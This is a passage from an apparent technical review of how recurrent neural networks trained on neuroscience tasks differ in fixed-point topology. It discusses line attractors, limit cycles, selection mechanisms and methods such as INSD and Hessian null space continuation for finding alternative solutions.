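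This theorem does not settle how many fixed points the approximating networks have. Gonon and Ortega (2020), in *Fading memory echo state networks are universal*, point out that it does not guarantee the echo state property, under which each infinitely long input history determines exactly one output history. They prove that networks with this property are also universal by building a network with no feedback loops, in which each layer passes a copy of the input to the next after a one-step delay, and a final layer combines the copies. If the longest delay is K steps, the state depends only on the last K + 1 inputs. At a constant input, this network therefore reaches the same fixed point within K + 1 steps from any starting state, and all the eigenvalues there are zero. Networks built this way for different functions have the same topology and the same eigenvalues.

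The problem appears even in a delay line of six linear units, which hold the current input and the previous five. One network outputs the current input minus the previous one, and a second outputs the current input minus the one from five steps ago. At any constant input, all six units settle at the same value and both outputs are zero. But if the input repeats every five steps, the second network outputs zero once the line has filled, while the first responds to every change.

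These theorems show that such networks exist, but they don't show that training finds them, and the networks may have to be very large. The result also excludes tasks that need permanent memory, such as a flip-flop with no limit on the time between pulses. But laboratory trials always end, so a network that kept the last 100 inputs could in principle perform 100-step flip-flop trials with a single fixed point and no attractors for the eight memories. The fact that two networks each have one attractor is therefore very weak evidence that they compute the same thing.

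### Several ways to select the relevant input

A line attractor is more specific than a single fixed point, but it is also compatible with several mechanisms. Pagan and colleagues studied this in rats performing a version of context-dependent integration. On each trial, a rat heard 1.3 seconds of randomly timed sound pulses, each from the left or right and either high or low in pitch. A cue indicated whether the rat should turn towards the side with more pulses, or turn right if most pulses were high and left if most were low.

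As explained earlier, a pulse shifts a state on the line by s · i, the dot product of the selection vector and the input direction, and the shift must be larger when the evidence is relevant. Pagan and colleagues split the difference between the two contexts into three parts:

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi∥ + s̄ · Δi⊥ + Δs · ī

Here Δ is the change between contexts and a bar marks the average over contexts. The first term, direct input modulation, comes from a change in the part of the input along the line. The second, indirect input modulation, comes from a change in the part perpendicular to the line. The third, selection-vector modulation, comes from a change in the recurrent dynamics. Any network that solves the task while keeping a line attractor uses some mixture of the three.

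A model with two state variables shows how little can be learned about the mixture from the fixed points. The first variable is the position along the line, and the second is the distance from it, which halves at every step. If s = (1, 1), the distance turns into lasting movement along the line as it shrinks. If s = (1, 0), the distance shrinks without causing lasting movement. The table gives one pure example of each mechanism, with the position along the line at the time of a relevant pulse, after one step, after two steps and in the long run.

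| Mechanism | s when relevant / irrelevant | i when relevant / irrelevant | Position after a relevant pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | (1, 0) / (1, 0) | (1, 0) / (0, 0) | 1, 1, 1, … 1 |
| Indirect input modulation | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | (0, 1) / (0, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0.75, … 1 |
| Selection-vector modulation | (1, 1) / (1, 0) | (0, 1) / (0, 1) | 0, 0.5, 0.75, … 1 |

In all three networks, a relevant pulse eventually moves the state by 1 and an irrelevant pulse has no lasting effect. All three also have the same line of fixed points in both contexts, with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5. Holding the evidence constant doesn't distinguish them either, because all three still have a line of fixed points when the evidence is irrelevant and have none when it is relevant.

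The mechanisms differ in timing. A pulse has its full effect at once under direct input modulation, but its effect builds up under indirect input modulation and selection-vector modulation, so a pulse that arrives one step before the choice counts in full in the first model and only half in the other two. Those two have the same time course along the line here, but under selection-vector modulation an irrelevant pulse still pushes the state off the line for a while.

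#### Variation among the rats

Pagan and colleagues trained many rats on the task and recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven of them. The rats all performed well, but they differed substantially from one another in both the neural and behavioural analyses. The theory predicted that the neural and behavioural differences would be correlated, since both depend on each rat's mixture of mechanisms, and the data supported this. Equally good performance on one task therefore did not mean that the rats selected the relevant evidence in the same way.

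It is less certain that the rats also shared a fixed-point topology. Pagan and colleagues hypothesized a line attractor and worked out its consequences, but did not measure fixed points. The recordings are consistent with the hypothesis. While the sounds were playing, choice-related activity moved along an almost straight line, which accounted for 73 per cent of the variance. The lines for the two contexts were on average 1.6 degrees apart. But a straight path over 1.3 seconds does not show that activity would stay where it was if the sounds stopped. A slow drift along a curve, like the one Marraffa and colleagues found in a trained network, could look much the same.

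This is clearer in artificial networks, because their dynamics are known. Pagan and colleagues engineered networks that covered the whole range of mixtures, but ordinary gradient descent produced only one corner of that range. For their study of alternative solutions, Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 standard networks on context-dependent integration, and all 40 had a line of fixed points in each context. A researcher who looked only at trained networks might therefore conclude that a line attractor is tied to one selection mechanism, when the association comes from the training method.

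This weakens the inference from a trained network to a brain. Even if both had a line attractor, the brain could use a mixture of mechanisms that training rarely produces. Standard recordings may not show which mechanisms the brain uses. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* notes that existing neural data could not distinguish a change in the selection vector from a change in the sensory input, which agrees with what Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found in monkeys.

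### What a fuller fixed-point analysis recovers

A careful fixed-point comparison does more than count fixed points at one input. Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for fixed points separately for each context and each sine-wave frequency, and they included the linearised dynamics in what they called the "computational scaffold" that networks share. The table shows how much these additions help in each of the cases above. "Full linear response" means the whole Jacobian, together with how small inputs affect the state and how the state affects the output.

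| Pair of networks | Fixed points at other constant inputs | Eigenvalues | Full linear response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-unit memories, w = 2 and 1.5 | Differ for inputs between 0.21 and 0.53 | Differ | Differs |
| Flip-flop and counter | Differ with a pulse held on | Same at zero input | Differs, but does not reveal the counting |
| Decay factors 0.99 and 0.5 | Same | Differ | Differs |
| Adder with two readouts | Same | Same | Differs, but does not reveal the error |
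| Slow mode and chain | Same | Differ, but mislead | Differs |
| Delay lines, one step and five | Same | Same | Differs |
| Three selection mechanisms | Same | Same | Differs |

Searching for fixed points at other inputs is most useful when the networks differ in how inputs move them between memories. If the first channel is held at +1, the flip-flop has four attractors, because one bit is fixed and the other two are free. The counter has no attractors, and its bits keep changing. A table of input-driven transitions would show the same difference more directly.

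Eigenvalues are a good guide to time scales in simple cases, but not for the chain. With 100 patterns and τ = 10, every eigenvalue of the chain is about −10, which suggests that the network loses a value within a few tenths of a unit of time, yet it carries the value for ten units. The eigenvalues give only the rate at which activity fades after the amplification along the chain has finished. Finding the amplification requires the whole Jacobian and the direction in which the input enters. These also give s and i in Pagan and colleagues' theory, so the full linear response separates the three selection mechanisms too.

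A linear analysis is reliable only for small inputs. In the counter, the switch units rest so far along the flat part of tanh that a linear analysis at any of the eight attractors predicts almost no response to the input, although a full pulse changes the count. Even on the tasks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied in 2019, the linear approximation fitted some architectures better than others. For one unit of relevant evidence, its output differed from 1 by an amount that depended on the architecture. Its predicted frequencies for the sine-wave networks also had small errors that varied systematically between architectures.

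The defender's reply does not help with the adder. When S = 1, the eigenvalue for the stored carry is exactly 1 at its fixed point, which suggests that the network may hold the carry with no safety margin. But the eigenvalue is the same for both readouts, and one of them works perfectly. Finding out which one fails requires running both networks on a long enough sum and checking the answers.

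## Different topologies that arise from ordinary training on one task

Networks that learn a task equally well sometimes have different topologies, even with the same architecture and training method. Whether they behave differently outside the training range depends largely on how fast their states move after a trial ends.

### Three ways to reach one target

The smallest example is Turner and colleagues' two-neuron network, which can reach its target by a fixed point, a limit cycle or a passing transient. Each trained network has four weights, so it can be treated as a point in four-dimensional space. A plane through one example of each type of solution captures 94 per cent of the variance of all the solutions, compared with 95 per cent for the best possible plane.

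On that plane, some solutions form a continuous set and others lie in separate regions. The topology changes partway along the continuous set, so small changes to the weights can change a network's topology while it still performs the task. The activation function also affects which topologies arise. When Turner and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, no network ended with a limit cycle.

They also analysed a linear version, h_t = W h_{t−1}, that must get from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in exactly two steps. In one family of exact solutions, the first row of W is (0, 0) and the second is (1/d, d), where d is any nonzero number. The first step takes the state to (0, 1/d) and the second to (0, 1). Every later step multiplies the state by d. With d = 0.5 it decays to zero, with d = 1 it stays at the target forever, with d = 2 it grows without limit, and with d = −1 it alternates between (0, 1) and (0,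 −1). All four networks have zero training error. Raising d smoothly from 0.5 to 2 turns the fixed point at the origin from an attractor into a saddle without any loss of performance. Within this family, d cannot change smoothly from positive to negative, because the weight 1/d grows without limit as d approaches zero.

### Timing and comparison tasks

Two neurons and an unusual task might exaggerate the variety, so Turner and colleagues also trained 400 vanilla networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks from neuroscience:

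- In delayed discrimination, two pulses with amplitudes between 2 and 10 arrive up to 24 steps apart, and the network reports which was larger.
- In interval discrimination, the network reports whether the wait before a first pulse was longer or shorter than the gap between that pulse and the next. Both last 10 to 30 steps.
- In interval reproduction, a Ready pulse and a Set pulse arrive 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network must produce a Go pulse after the same interval again.

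Networks with the same settings learned different solutions. In interval reproduction, one network timed the two intervals in separate parts of its state space. Its path after Ready was nearly circular, and when no Set pulse came, its state followed a limit cycle. Another network used a single path for both intervals. Ready started a countdown from the longest trained interval, and Set moved the state back to an earlier point on the path. If Set came too late, the countdown ran out and the network produced Go before Set arrived. No training trial had an interval longer than 50 steps, so this fault never affected the training error.

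In delayed discrimination, one network stored the amplitude of the first pulse at slow points, with a different point for each amplitude, and another stored it on limit cycles. Because the delay varied, the second pulse reached the oscillating network at an unpredictable phase, but the network still compared the two amplitudes correctly. Its output did not oscillate within the training range, but it did with larger amplitudes and longer delays.

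### A graph that includes inputs and outputs

These tasks depend on what the state does on its way between fixed points, so a graph of fixed points would leave out much of the solution. Turner and colleagues instead reduced each network to a graph of its responses:

1. Run the network without input from a chosen state, and record its path as a chain of nodes, each labelled with the output there.
2. Deliver the task's pulses at permitted moments. After each one, let the network run until it repeats itself or almost stops.
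3. Join each new path to an earlier one if the two converge.
4. Merge neighbouring nodes by a list of local rules until no rule applies.

To decide whether two paths converge, the method compares the distance between their states with the size of the steps the network is taking there:

score = 2‖h − h′‖ / (s(h) + s(h′)),

where s(h) is the length of the network's next step from h. A run of low scores along both paths means that they have merged. In the finished graph, each node is a region of states that have the same output and the same possible pasts and futures. Each edge is either a particular input pulse or movement without input, and a limit cycle can appear as a node with an edge back to itself. Such a graph would separate the flip-flop from the counter described earlier.

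The compression discards durations, so the graph of an interval-reproduction network does not show that the two intervals are equal. The result also depends on the threshold for merging paths. Because the method uses only inputs that the task allows, such as one Ready and one Set per trial, it can miss an attractor that the network reaches only after a disturbance.

### Graph types and behaviour outside the training range

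The 400 networks for each task fell mostly into a few types.

| Task | Most common graph types | Share of the 400 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | 4 | 93% |
| Interval discrimination | 4 | 88% |
| Delayed discrimination | 8 | 69% |

Turner and colleagues refer to "a handful" of types. That description fits the two timing tasks better than delayed discrimination, where nearly a third of the networks fell outside the eight most common types. Delayed discrimination has many possible input amplitudes, and the method compressed its graphs less, so some of the extra types may come from incomplete merging. The mix of types also varied with architecture. In interval reproduction, the most common type among GRUs did not occur in any of the 400 vanilla networks, although vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs shared other types.

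Networks with different graph types responded differently outside the training range. For example, a network with a limit cycle after Ready could wait indefinitely for Set, but one with a single countdown could not. The difference in topology thus indicated a difference in function that the training inputs could not have shown. This supports half of the proxy claim, that networks with different topologies are likely to differ in their wider behaviour.

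The support is weaker than it looks, because the method builds each graph from outputs and from runs longer than any trial. The graph is therefore to some extent a summary of behaviour outside the training range, and it almost has to agree with that behaviour. For a more independent test, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the graph type from activity recorded during ordinary trials, using features such as the curvature and speed of the paths. On new networks it did better than chance, but it confused the two most common types in interval reproduction, which differ only after the Go pulse. An experimenter who records only ordinary trials would therefore learn something about the topology but could miss a difference of this kind.

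There was less support for the other half of the claim, that a shared topology implies shared behaviour. Turner and colleagues also trained networks on context-dependent integration, and all of them formed an approximate line attractor. They then tested these networks on unusual sequences of evidence whose correct total was zero. The size of the errors varied considerably, even among networks with very low training error, and did not correlate significantly with measures of the linearised dynamics, such as the second-largest eigenvalue. These differences were only of degree, but comparing topologies would not have revealed any of them.

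Context-dependent integration produces one topology, whereas the timing tasks produce several. Turner and colleagues conjecture that this is because the tasks in the 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues require an informative output at every moment, while their own require one only at the end of a trial. A network that must report a running total has less freedom in how it reaches the final answer. The results of McMahan and colleagues fit this explanation only in part. Their networks also answered at the end, and in the simplest task their topologies varied with the noise. With three or more input streams the topologies did not vary with it, so the timing of the output can't be the only factor.

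### Slow points or limit cycles in short-term memory

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained about 80,000 networks to find out what determines which topology a network develops. In their simplest task, the network starts from a given state, keeps its output at 0 for a delay, and then raises it to 1 for a short response. The task does not specify what happens after the response.

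Networks solved the task in two ways. In some, the state moved slowly through a region of slow points during the delay, then settled where the output stayed at 1. In others, the state followed a limit cycle, with an output of 0 on one part of the cycle and 1 on another. Both kinds of network produced a similar sequence of activity during the trial, but only those with a limit cycle kept repeating the response afterwards.

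Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was enough to switch the solution between slow points and a limit cycle. With a delay of 75 milliseconds, a 100-unit network trained at a rate of 10⁻⁴ used slow points, one trained at 10⁻² used a limit cycle, and one trained at 1 failed. In another run, a single network formed slow points early in training and later replaced them with a limit cycle.

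#### Why long delays favour limit cycles

Kurtkaya and colleagues explain this with two one-parameter models. The slow-point model is

dx/dt = x² + r,

where r is small and positive, so a ghost of two merged fixed points slows the state near x = 0. Starting from 0, the state escapes after a time π/(2√r), so a delay of T requires r = π²/(4T²). In the limit-cycle model, x = sin(2πrt), and the output switches from 0 to 1 when x becomes negative, after half a period. A delay of T then requires r = 1/(2T). Doubling the delay means cutting r to a quarter in the slow-point model but only to a half in the limit-cycle model.

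The error in both models has a sharp V-shaped minimum. Its slope does not shrink near the bottom, so training keeps stepping from one side to the other. If a step makes the network so slow that the response comes after the end of the trial, the output is 0 throughout. A small change in r then makes no difference to the error, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. The largest learning rate that avoids this is the distance from the minimum to the flat region, divided by the slope. For a response as long as the delay, with time measured in units of the network's time constant, it is

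slow points: 3π⁴/(32T⁴)

limit cycle: 1/(24T²)

Doubling the delay divides the largest safe rate by 16 for slow points and by 4 for the limit cycle. If the delay is much longer than the response, these factors become 32 and 8.

These exponents depend on which parameter training adjusts. If it adjusted √r instead of r in the slow-point model, the exponent for equal delay and response would be 2, the same as for the limit cycle. Small changes in a network's weights usually change its speed proportionally, as changes in r do, but full networks provide better evidence. Kurtkaya and colleagues trained full networks to wait after one of two cues and then respond on the matching output. The highest learning rate at which slow points emerged was inversely proportional to the delay raised to the power 4.05 ± 0.10. For the highest rate at which networks learned at all, the power was 2.72 ± 0.07. Both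 values lie in the predicted ranges. At a fixed learning rate, training can therefore produce either topology when the delay is short, produces only limit cycles when it is longer, and fails when it is longer still.

#### A small change to the task

Kurtkaya and colleagues found an even larger effect from an apparently trivial change, which was to require the output of some networks to return to 0 for 30 milliseconds after the response. Among 1,600 networks of rank 2, this made limit cycles much more common. When full networks had to keep the output at 0 for 50 milliseconds, slow-point solutions no longer appeared. A limit cycle brings the output back to 0 anyway, whereas the slow-point networks had settled in a state where it stayed at 1.

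This is a practical problem when comparing a network with an animal. In many experiments the animal gets a reward as soon as it responds, with no required period of silence. A modeller who adds such a period for convenience may get a limit cycle for that reason alone.

The two categories are also less distinct than the experiment suggests. Kurtkaya and colleagues sorted the full networks by the frequencies in their activity and did not search each one for fixed points. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes networks that combine the two. Their activity slowed near slow points during the delay but eventually converged to a limit cycle, and the only true fixed points were at the centre of the cycle. Searching such a network with a loose tolerance would find slow points, even though running it for long enough would reveal an oscillation.

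### Reinforcement and supervised learning

McMahan and colleagues found that the learning rule made almost no difference to topology on noisy tasks, but Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) report a large difference in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*. They trained ReLU networks of 250 units on a simple decision task and on context-dependent integration, with a delay between the evidence and the choice. They trained some networks with supervised learning, which provides the correct response for every time step, and others with reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and an algorithm called PPO makes the rewarded ones more likely. Training stopped at 95 per cent accuracy in both cases.

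They then held the evidence constant for much longer than in a trial and observed how the state evolved. The supervised networks nearly always settled at a fixed point, but the reinforcement-trained networks often kept oscillating, especially when the evidence was weak. Stronger initial weights made oscillation much more common under reinforcement learning but had almost no effect under supervised learning.

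The networks were more alike at the decision stage. Networks trained by reinforcement had two stable fixed points, one for each choice, and supervised networks could have the same pair. The two kinds of network could therefore match when compared at the decision-stage input, but would differ when compared with the evidence switched on.

Kononov and colleagues call the oscillations quasi-periodic, but their test does not establish that. They looked for a pair of complex eigenvalues with magnitude above 1 in the linear system formed by the active units. Such a pair means that nearby states spiral away from the fixed point, but it does not determine whether they end up on a limit cycle or in quasi-periodic motion.

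The studies' results could differ for several reasons. McMahan and colleagues started all their networks with recurrent weights of the same strength, and the newer study found that the effect of reinforcement depended on that strength. Their method might also have missed the oscillations. They compared the positions of fixed points and counted unstable ones as attractors, so a network that oscillates around one unstable point could look the same as one that rests at a single stable point.

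Learning from rewards probably does not explain the difference on its own. The Hebbian rule and the genetic algorithm in the earlier study also used a measure of success instead of a detailed error signal, yet their networks matched those trained by backpropagation. Kononov and colleagues tested only one algorithm of each kind, so the number or size of the weight updates might matter as much as the reward.

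It is also unclear whether the oscillations affect behaviour. Kononov and colleagues argue that the oscillations help the network integrate ambiguous evidence, because they are more common when evidence is weak and their emergence correlates with gains in performance. But the researchers did not suppress the oscillations to see whether performance suffered, and they acknowledge that the oscillations could be a by-product of training. In a normal trial, the evidence ends before the state has had much time to settle, so two networks with different long-run behaviour might respond almost identically.

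### Different fixed points, nearly the same memory

Ságodi and colleagues studied a case where differences in topology clearly have little effect during a trial. They trained networks to remember an angle, either by adding up angular velocity to track a heading or by storing the direction of a target for a later eye movement. The networks were GRUs, LSTMs and vanilla RNNs with one of three activation functions. Each network had 64, 128 or 256 units, and there were ten of each kind and size. Noise perturbed their states during training.

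The perfect solution is a ring of fixed points, one for each angle, but training never finds it exactly. Most of the trained networks had a ring on which attractors alternated with saddles, and the number of each varied widely. In a less common solution, the state moved slowly along limit cycles around a ring that repelled it. The graph distance that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used could not have compared many of these networks.

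The networks still stored angles well for the 256 steps of a training trial because, as with the perturbed rings described earlier, the state returns to the ring quickly but moves along it slowly. Such a ring typically has either fixed points, with alternating attractors and saddles around the ring, or no fixed points, in which case it is a limit cycle.

The slow motion also limits the error. If φ is the velocity along the ring and ‖φ‖∞ its greatest magnitude, then after time t the stored value has drifted by at most

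t · ‖φ‖∞,

because a state can't travel further than its top speed multiplied by the time. Ságodi and colleagues state the bound for the error averaged over all stored values. It makes no reference to the number of fixed points.

Suppose that three networks each store an angle θ on a ring, and that θ drifts by at most ε = 10⁻⁴ radians per step. In two of them, θ changes at a rate of −ε sin(nθ), which gives n attractors and n saddles. In the third, θ changes at a constant rate ε, so the ring is a limit cycle.

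| Structure on the ring | Largest error after 256 steps | Largest error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 attractors, 4 saddles | 1.5° | 45° |
| 12 attractors, 12 saddles | 1.5° | 15° |
| Limit cycle | 1.5° | 180° |

After one trial, the largest errors did not distinguish the networks. In the long run, a network with point attractors moves every stored angle to the nearest attractor, so more attractors make the memory more accurate. The limit cycle carries every stored angle all the way around the ring, and a fixed readout can't correct for the elapsed time. The trained networks followed this pattern. During a trial, the top speed along the ring bounded their errors, and over very long times the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points.

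These results are compatible with those of Turner and colleagues and of Kurtkaya and colleagues, because the network states move at such different speeds. In Kurtkaya's limit-cycle model, the unwanted second response begins only two delays after the first, whereas the stored angle in the example above takes about 31,000 steps, or more than 120 trials, to drift halfway round. A difference in topology therefore predicts a difference in behaviour only over times long enough for the state to move an appreciable distance.

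Among networks that remember an angle, Ságodi and colleagues' argument covers only those in which each stored value corresponds smoothly to a state, the drift is slow, and the memory survives both noise in the state and small changes to the dynamics. Networks that pass activity along a chain, like the low-activity solution of Qian and Pehlevan, do not meet the first condition. The networks in the study also had linear readouts, which limit the possible solutions, and the error analysis included only networks that had learned the task well.

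### What changes the spread of solutions

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures among networks trained on one task with one loss function, although the relative independence of the units behind one of the rhythms largely persisted across runs. It concludes that only repeated training can separate recurring features from accidents of a single run.

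Huang and colleagues measured this variety in 3,400 vanilla networks. They trained each network on the flip-flop, delayed discrimination, sine-wave generation or path integration, in which a network tracks its position from its direction and speed. Each setting had 50 networks, normally with 128 units. Training stopped soon after a network reached a fixed error for its task, so the networks they compared had learned about equally well.

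They measured how much the networks differed at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial, or of the delay in delayed discrimination, and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they averaged the Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) distance between pairs of networks. DSA compares how states move over time and does not count fixed points. For weights, they measured the distance between two recurrent weight matrices after renumbering the units to match as closely as possible.

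| Change | Spread in behaviour | Spread in dynamics | Spread in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Mixed | Smaller | Larger |
| Stronger feature learning | Mixed | Smaller | Larger |
| Larger network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Structural regularisation | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Feature learning means training substantially reshapes the network's internal activity instead of slightly adjusting a random starting point. Structural regularisation means constraining the weights during training.

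Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding independent input and output channels. In delayed discrimination, they also tried a longer delay and an extra output that had to report the size of the difference between the pulses. All three changes made the networks' dynamics and their errors on longer trials more alike, so the "mixed" effect on behaviour in the table does not come from these tests. The results support what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle, that a harder task leaves fewer workable solutions. The weights became less alike, which Huang and colleagues attribute to good solutions lying further apart in weight space. But the distance also grows if the weights become larger, so part of the increase might come from their size.

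The effect of a longer delay agrees with the results of Kurtkaya and colleagues, who found that short delays allowed both slow points and limit cycles but longer ones allowed only limit cycles. These results do not imply that a given task has a standard topology. Huang and colleagues say that networks solve delayed discrimination with fixed points, but Turner and colleagues found limit cycles in some networks trained on nearly the same task.

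Networks can behave differently even when the spread in their errors is small. If the correct output is +1, a network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 1. So does a network that outputs +1 three quarters of the time and −1 the rest of the time. A single average of how much the networks' dynamics differ has a similar weakness, since it can fall either because all the networks become slightly more alike or because a minority solution disappears.

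Network size may also explain part of the disagreement about how universal topology is. Turner and colleagues trained networks of 20 to 50 units and found many solutions, while Maheswaranathan and colleagues included networks of 64 and 256 units and found few. The tasks also differed, so this comparison can't separate the effects of size and task. One could separate them by training networks of several sizes on the interval-reproduction task and counting the graph types at each size.

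## Searching on purpose for solutions with a different topology

Because training favours simple solutions, agreement among trained networks can't show that the task requires the topology they share. All 40 of Qian and Pehlevan's ordinary networks formed lines of fixed points in context-dependent integration, which suggests that such training produces a different topology less than about 7 per cent of the time. But the result doesn't show whether there are other solutions that training almost never reaches. A single network that performs the task with a different topology would show that the task does not require the usual one. A failed search would be weaker evidence, because the search method might be poor.

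### Penalising similarity to earlier networks

Qian and Pehlevan's method, Iterative Neural Similarity Deflation (INSD), trains networks one after another and penalises each for resembling the earlier ones:

1. Train a reference network in the ordinary way, by minimising the mean squared error of its output, L.
2. Train a second network on the same task with the loss L′ = L + λ·S(R₂⊥, R₁⊥). R₁ and R₂ are the activities of the reference and the second network in response to the same inputs, the sign ⊥ marks the part of the activity that the readout ignores, and S measures similarity.
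3. Train a third network with a penalty for similarity to each of the first two, and so on.

The networks had 128 tanh units, and λ was 0.05. Qian and Pehlevan call the second and third networks alt-1 and alt-2.

The penalty applies only to activity that the readout ignores, because two networks that solve the same task must produce nearly the same output. The output is a weighted sum of the activity, so part of the second network's activity will always predict the part of the reference network's activity that drives the output. Penalising the second network for this would work against learning the task.

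S is the share of the reference network's activity that the best linear prediction from the second network can explain:

S = 1 − min_M ‖R₂⊥M − R₁⊥‖² / ‖R₁⊥‖²

(In practice they add a small term for numerical stability.) The direction of the prediction matters. Suppose the second network copies the reference solution exactly, in three dimensions with a variance of 1 each, and adds unrelated activity with a total variance of 97. The reference would explain only 3 per cent of the second network's variance, so a penalty based on that prediction would nearly vanish even though the network had found nothing new. The second network would still predict the reference perfectly, so S would stay at 1. Qian and Pehlevan show that unrelated activity can also drive CKA towards zero, which is why they did not use it.

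S measures geometry, not topology. A network could lower S by bending the usual cube of attractors into a shape that no linear map can straighten, and its fixed-point topology would still match the reference's. If penalised networks do lose their attractors, that is an empirical finding, because the method doesn't guarantee it.

### Three tasks without the usual attractors

For each task, Qian and Pehlevan compared the penalised networks with 40 ordinary ones, ten at each of four initial weight strengths. When searching for fixed points, they accepted values of q up to 5 × 10⁻⁴. This tolerance is loose enough to include slow points, so an overly strict tolerance can't explain a missing line or ring.

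In context-dependent integration, each trial lasted 100 steps, and the network received only the cue during the first 25. The ordinary networks moved to a separate region of the state space for each context and then along a line of slow points. Alt-1's activity oscillated instead. Its fixed points were unstable, and it did not use them, at least directly, to store the running total. Its trajectories in the two contexts differed more in shape than in location, so a linear decoder identified the context less accurately than a nonlinear one. Alt-2's activity also oscillated, but much faster.

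For the 3-bit flip-flop, the ordinary networks formed the usual cube of attractors. In alt-1, no fixed point stabilised any of the eight outputs. Alt-2 had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but all eight were unstable. Comparing only the positions of the fixed points would therefore have matched alt-2 to the reference, but comparing their stability showed the difference. Both penalised networks made slight but noticeable output errors.

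The third task, MemoryPro, requires a network to remember an angle through a delay of variable length and report it when a cue disappears. Ordinary networks store the angle on a ring of fixed points. When the response begins, this ring moves into the directions that the readout uses. In alt-1, the search found a line of unstable fixed points instead of a ring. Activity and the direction that encoded the angle rotated together throughout the delay, but trajectories for different angles kept their order.

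Under conditions like those in training, the ordinary networks usually performed better. Qian and Pehlevan then varied the noise and stretched the trials, or, in MemoryPro, varied the share of the stimulus and memory periods that the memory period took up:

- In context-dependent integration, alt-2 did moderately better than the ordinary networks when the noise was high, and longer trials did not harm it.
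- In the flip-flop, most networks performed almost identically, but alt-2 had a moderate advantage at high noise.
- In MemoryPro, alt-1 did better when both the noise and the memory share were high, and clearly worse when the memory share was low. Alt-2 never did better than the ordinary networks, and Qian and Pehlevan suggest that it had simply not learned the task as well.

These results show that the penalised networks differ in function as well as in appearance. They are weaker evidence that solutions without attractors are generally more robust, because each comparison uses only one alt-1 and one alt-2 network alongside 40 ordinary ones, and another penalised network might have different strengths.

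### How a network can remember without a stable fixed point

The one-unit network with a weight of −2, which alternates between about +0.96 and −0.96, shows how this is possible. Two unconnected copies can alternate with either the same sign or opposite signs at every moment. Both patterns are stable, so the pair stores one bit indefinitely, although its only fixed point is unstable.

This bit can't be read from any weighted sum of the two activities, because no straight line separates the in-step states, (+, +) and (−, −), from the out-of-step states, (+, −) and (−, +). Adding two tanh units that respond to the sum of the activities would make the bit readable. A linear decoder may have had trouble with the context in alt-1 for a similar reason.

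*Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why a learning system might use oscillations. Gradient descent can learn a link between two distant events only if a small change in the earlier state still affects the later one. In the ordinary one-bit memory, a deviation from an attractor shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step, so less than a fifty-millionth of it remains after ten steps, which makes the memory reliable but causes the learning signal to vanish. On a limit cycle, a shift along the cycle neither grows nor shrinks on average, so the signal persists.

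A line attractor also preserves the signal but, unlike a stable limit cycle, rarely survives small changes to the weights. Park and colleagues conjecture that only periodic and quasi-periodic attractors both preserve the signal and survive such changes. In their theory, the phase difference between two oscillations can hold a memory. Qian and Pehlevan note that their own oscillating solutions resemble those in this theory, but they did not test whether their networks store information that way.

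### Moving away from a trained network

INSD trains each alternative from scratch, so it does not show how the alternative relates to the original. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, start from a trained network, which they call the anchor, and change its weights gradually while keeping its outputs nearly the same. They measure the change in output with a function-matching loss,

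L(θ) = ½ E‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²,

where θ₀ is the anchor's weights, θ the current weights, f the network's output and E an average over a fixed set of inputs. The loss is zero at the anchor and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero. A small change of weights δ therefore raises it by only about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Along an eigenvector of H with an eigenvalue near zero, the weights can change with almost no effect on the output. Hessian Null Space Continuation (HNC) repeats three steps:

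1. Move the weights a short distance along these flat directions.
2. Take a few steps of gradient descent on the function-matching loss to correct most of the drift in the output.
3. If the loss is still above a ceiling, undo the move and try a shorter one. Recompute the flat directions from time to time, because they change as the weights move.

The walk can be undirected, in which case it follows a random flat direction, or steered towards a larger value of some quantity φ, such as the distance from the anchor's representation. A steered walk moves along

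d = (I + H/μ)⁻¹∇φ,

which multiplies the part of the gradient along each eigenvector by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where λ is now that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If λ is a hundredth of μ, 99 per cent of that part remains, and if λ is a hundred times μ, about 1 per cent does.

Holding the outputs fixed can keep the task loss steadier than holding the task loss itself fixed. Training stops before the gradient of the task loss reaches exactly zero, so even a direction that is flat for the task loss can have a slight slope, and the error accumulates. On four flip-flop networks, Huang and colleagues followed the flat direction in which the task loss rose fastest. After 300 steps, the task loss had grown roughly tenfold when they held the task loss fixed, but stayed within 10 per cent of its original value when they held the outputs fixed.

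The number of flat directions depends on the threshold, because the eigenvalues decline smoothly, with no gap separating flat directions from the rest. The flip-flop networks had 4,611 parameters. About 4,418 directions counted as flat with a threshold of a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, and about 1,701 with a threshold of a ten-millionth.

### From eight fixed points to a continuous manifold

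Huang and colleagues applied HNC to five flip-flop networks of 64 tanh units, each with the usual eight stable fixed points. From each of these networks they ran three undirected walks, three walks steered by CKA, and three walks steered by Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA). The task loss stayed below 0.01 throughout.

In the undirected walk analysed in detail, a continuous manifold (a connected set of states) replaced the eight fixed points. The manifold had eight distinct regions, one for each memory. Without input, the state kept moving within its region, mostly in directions that do not affect the readout, so the output stayed steady. The steered walks changed the number of fixed points and produced other arrangements of states.

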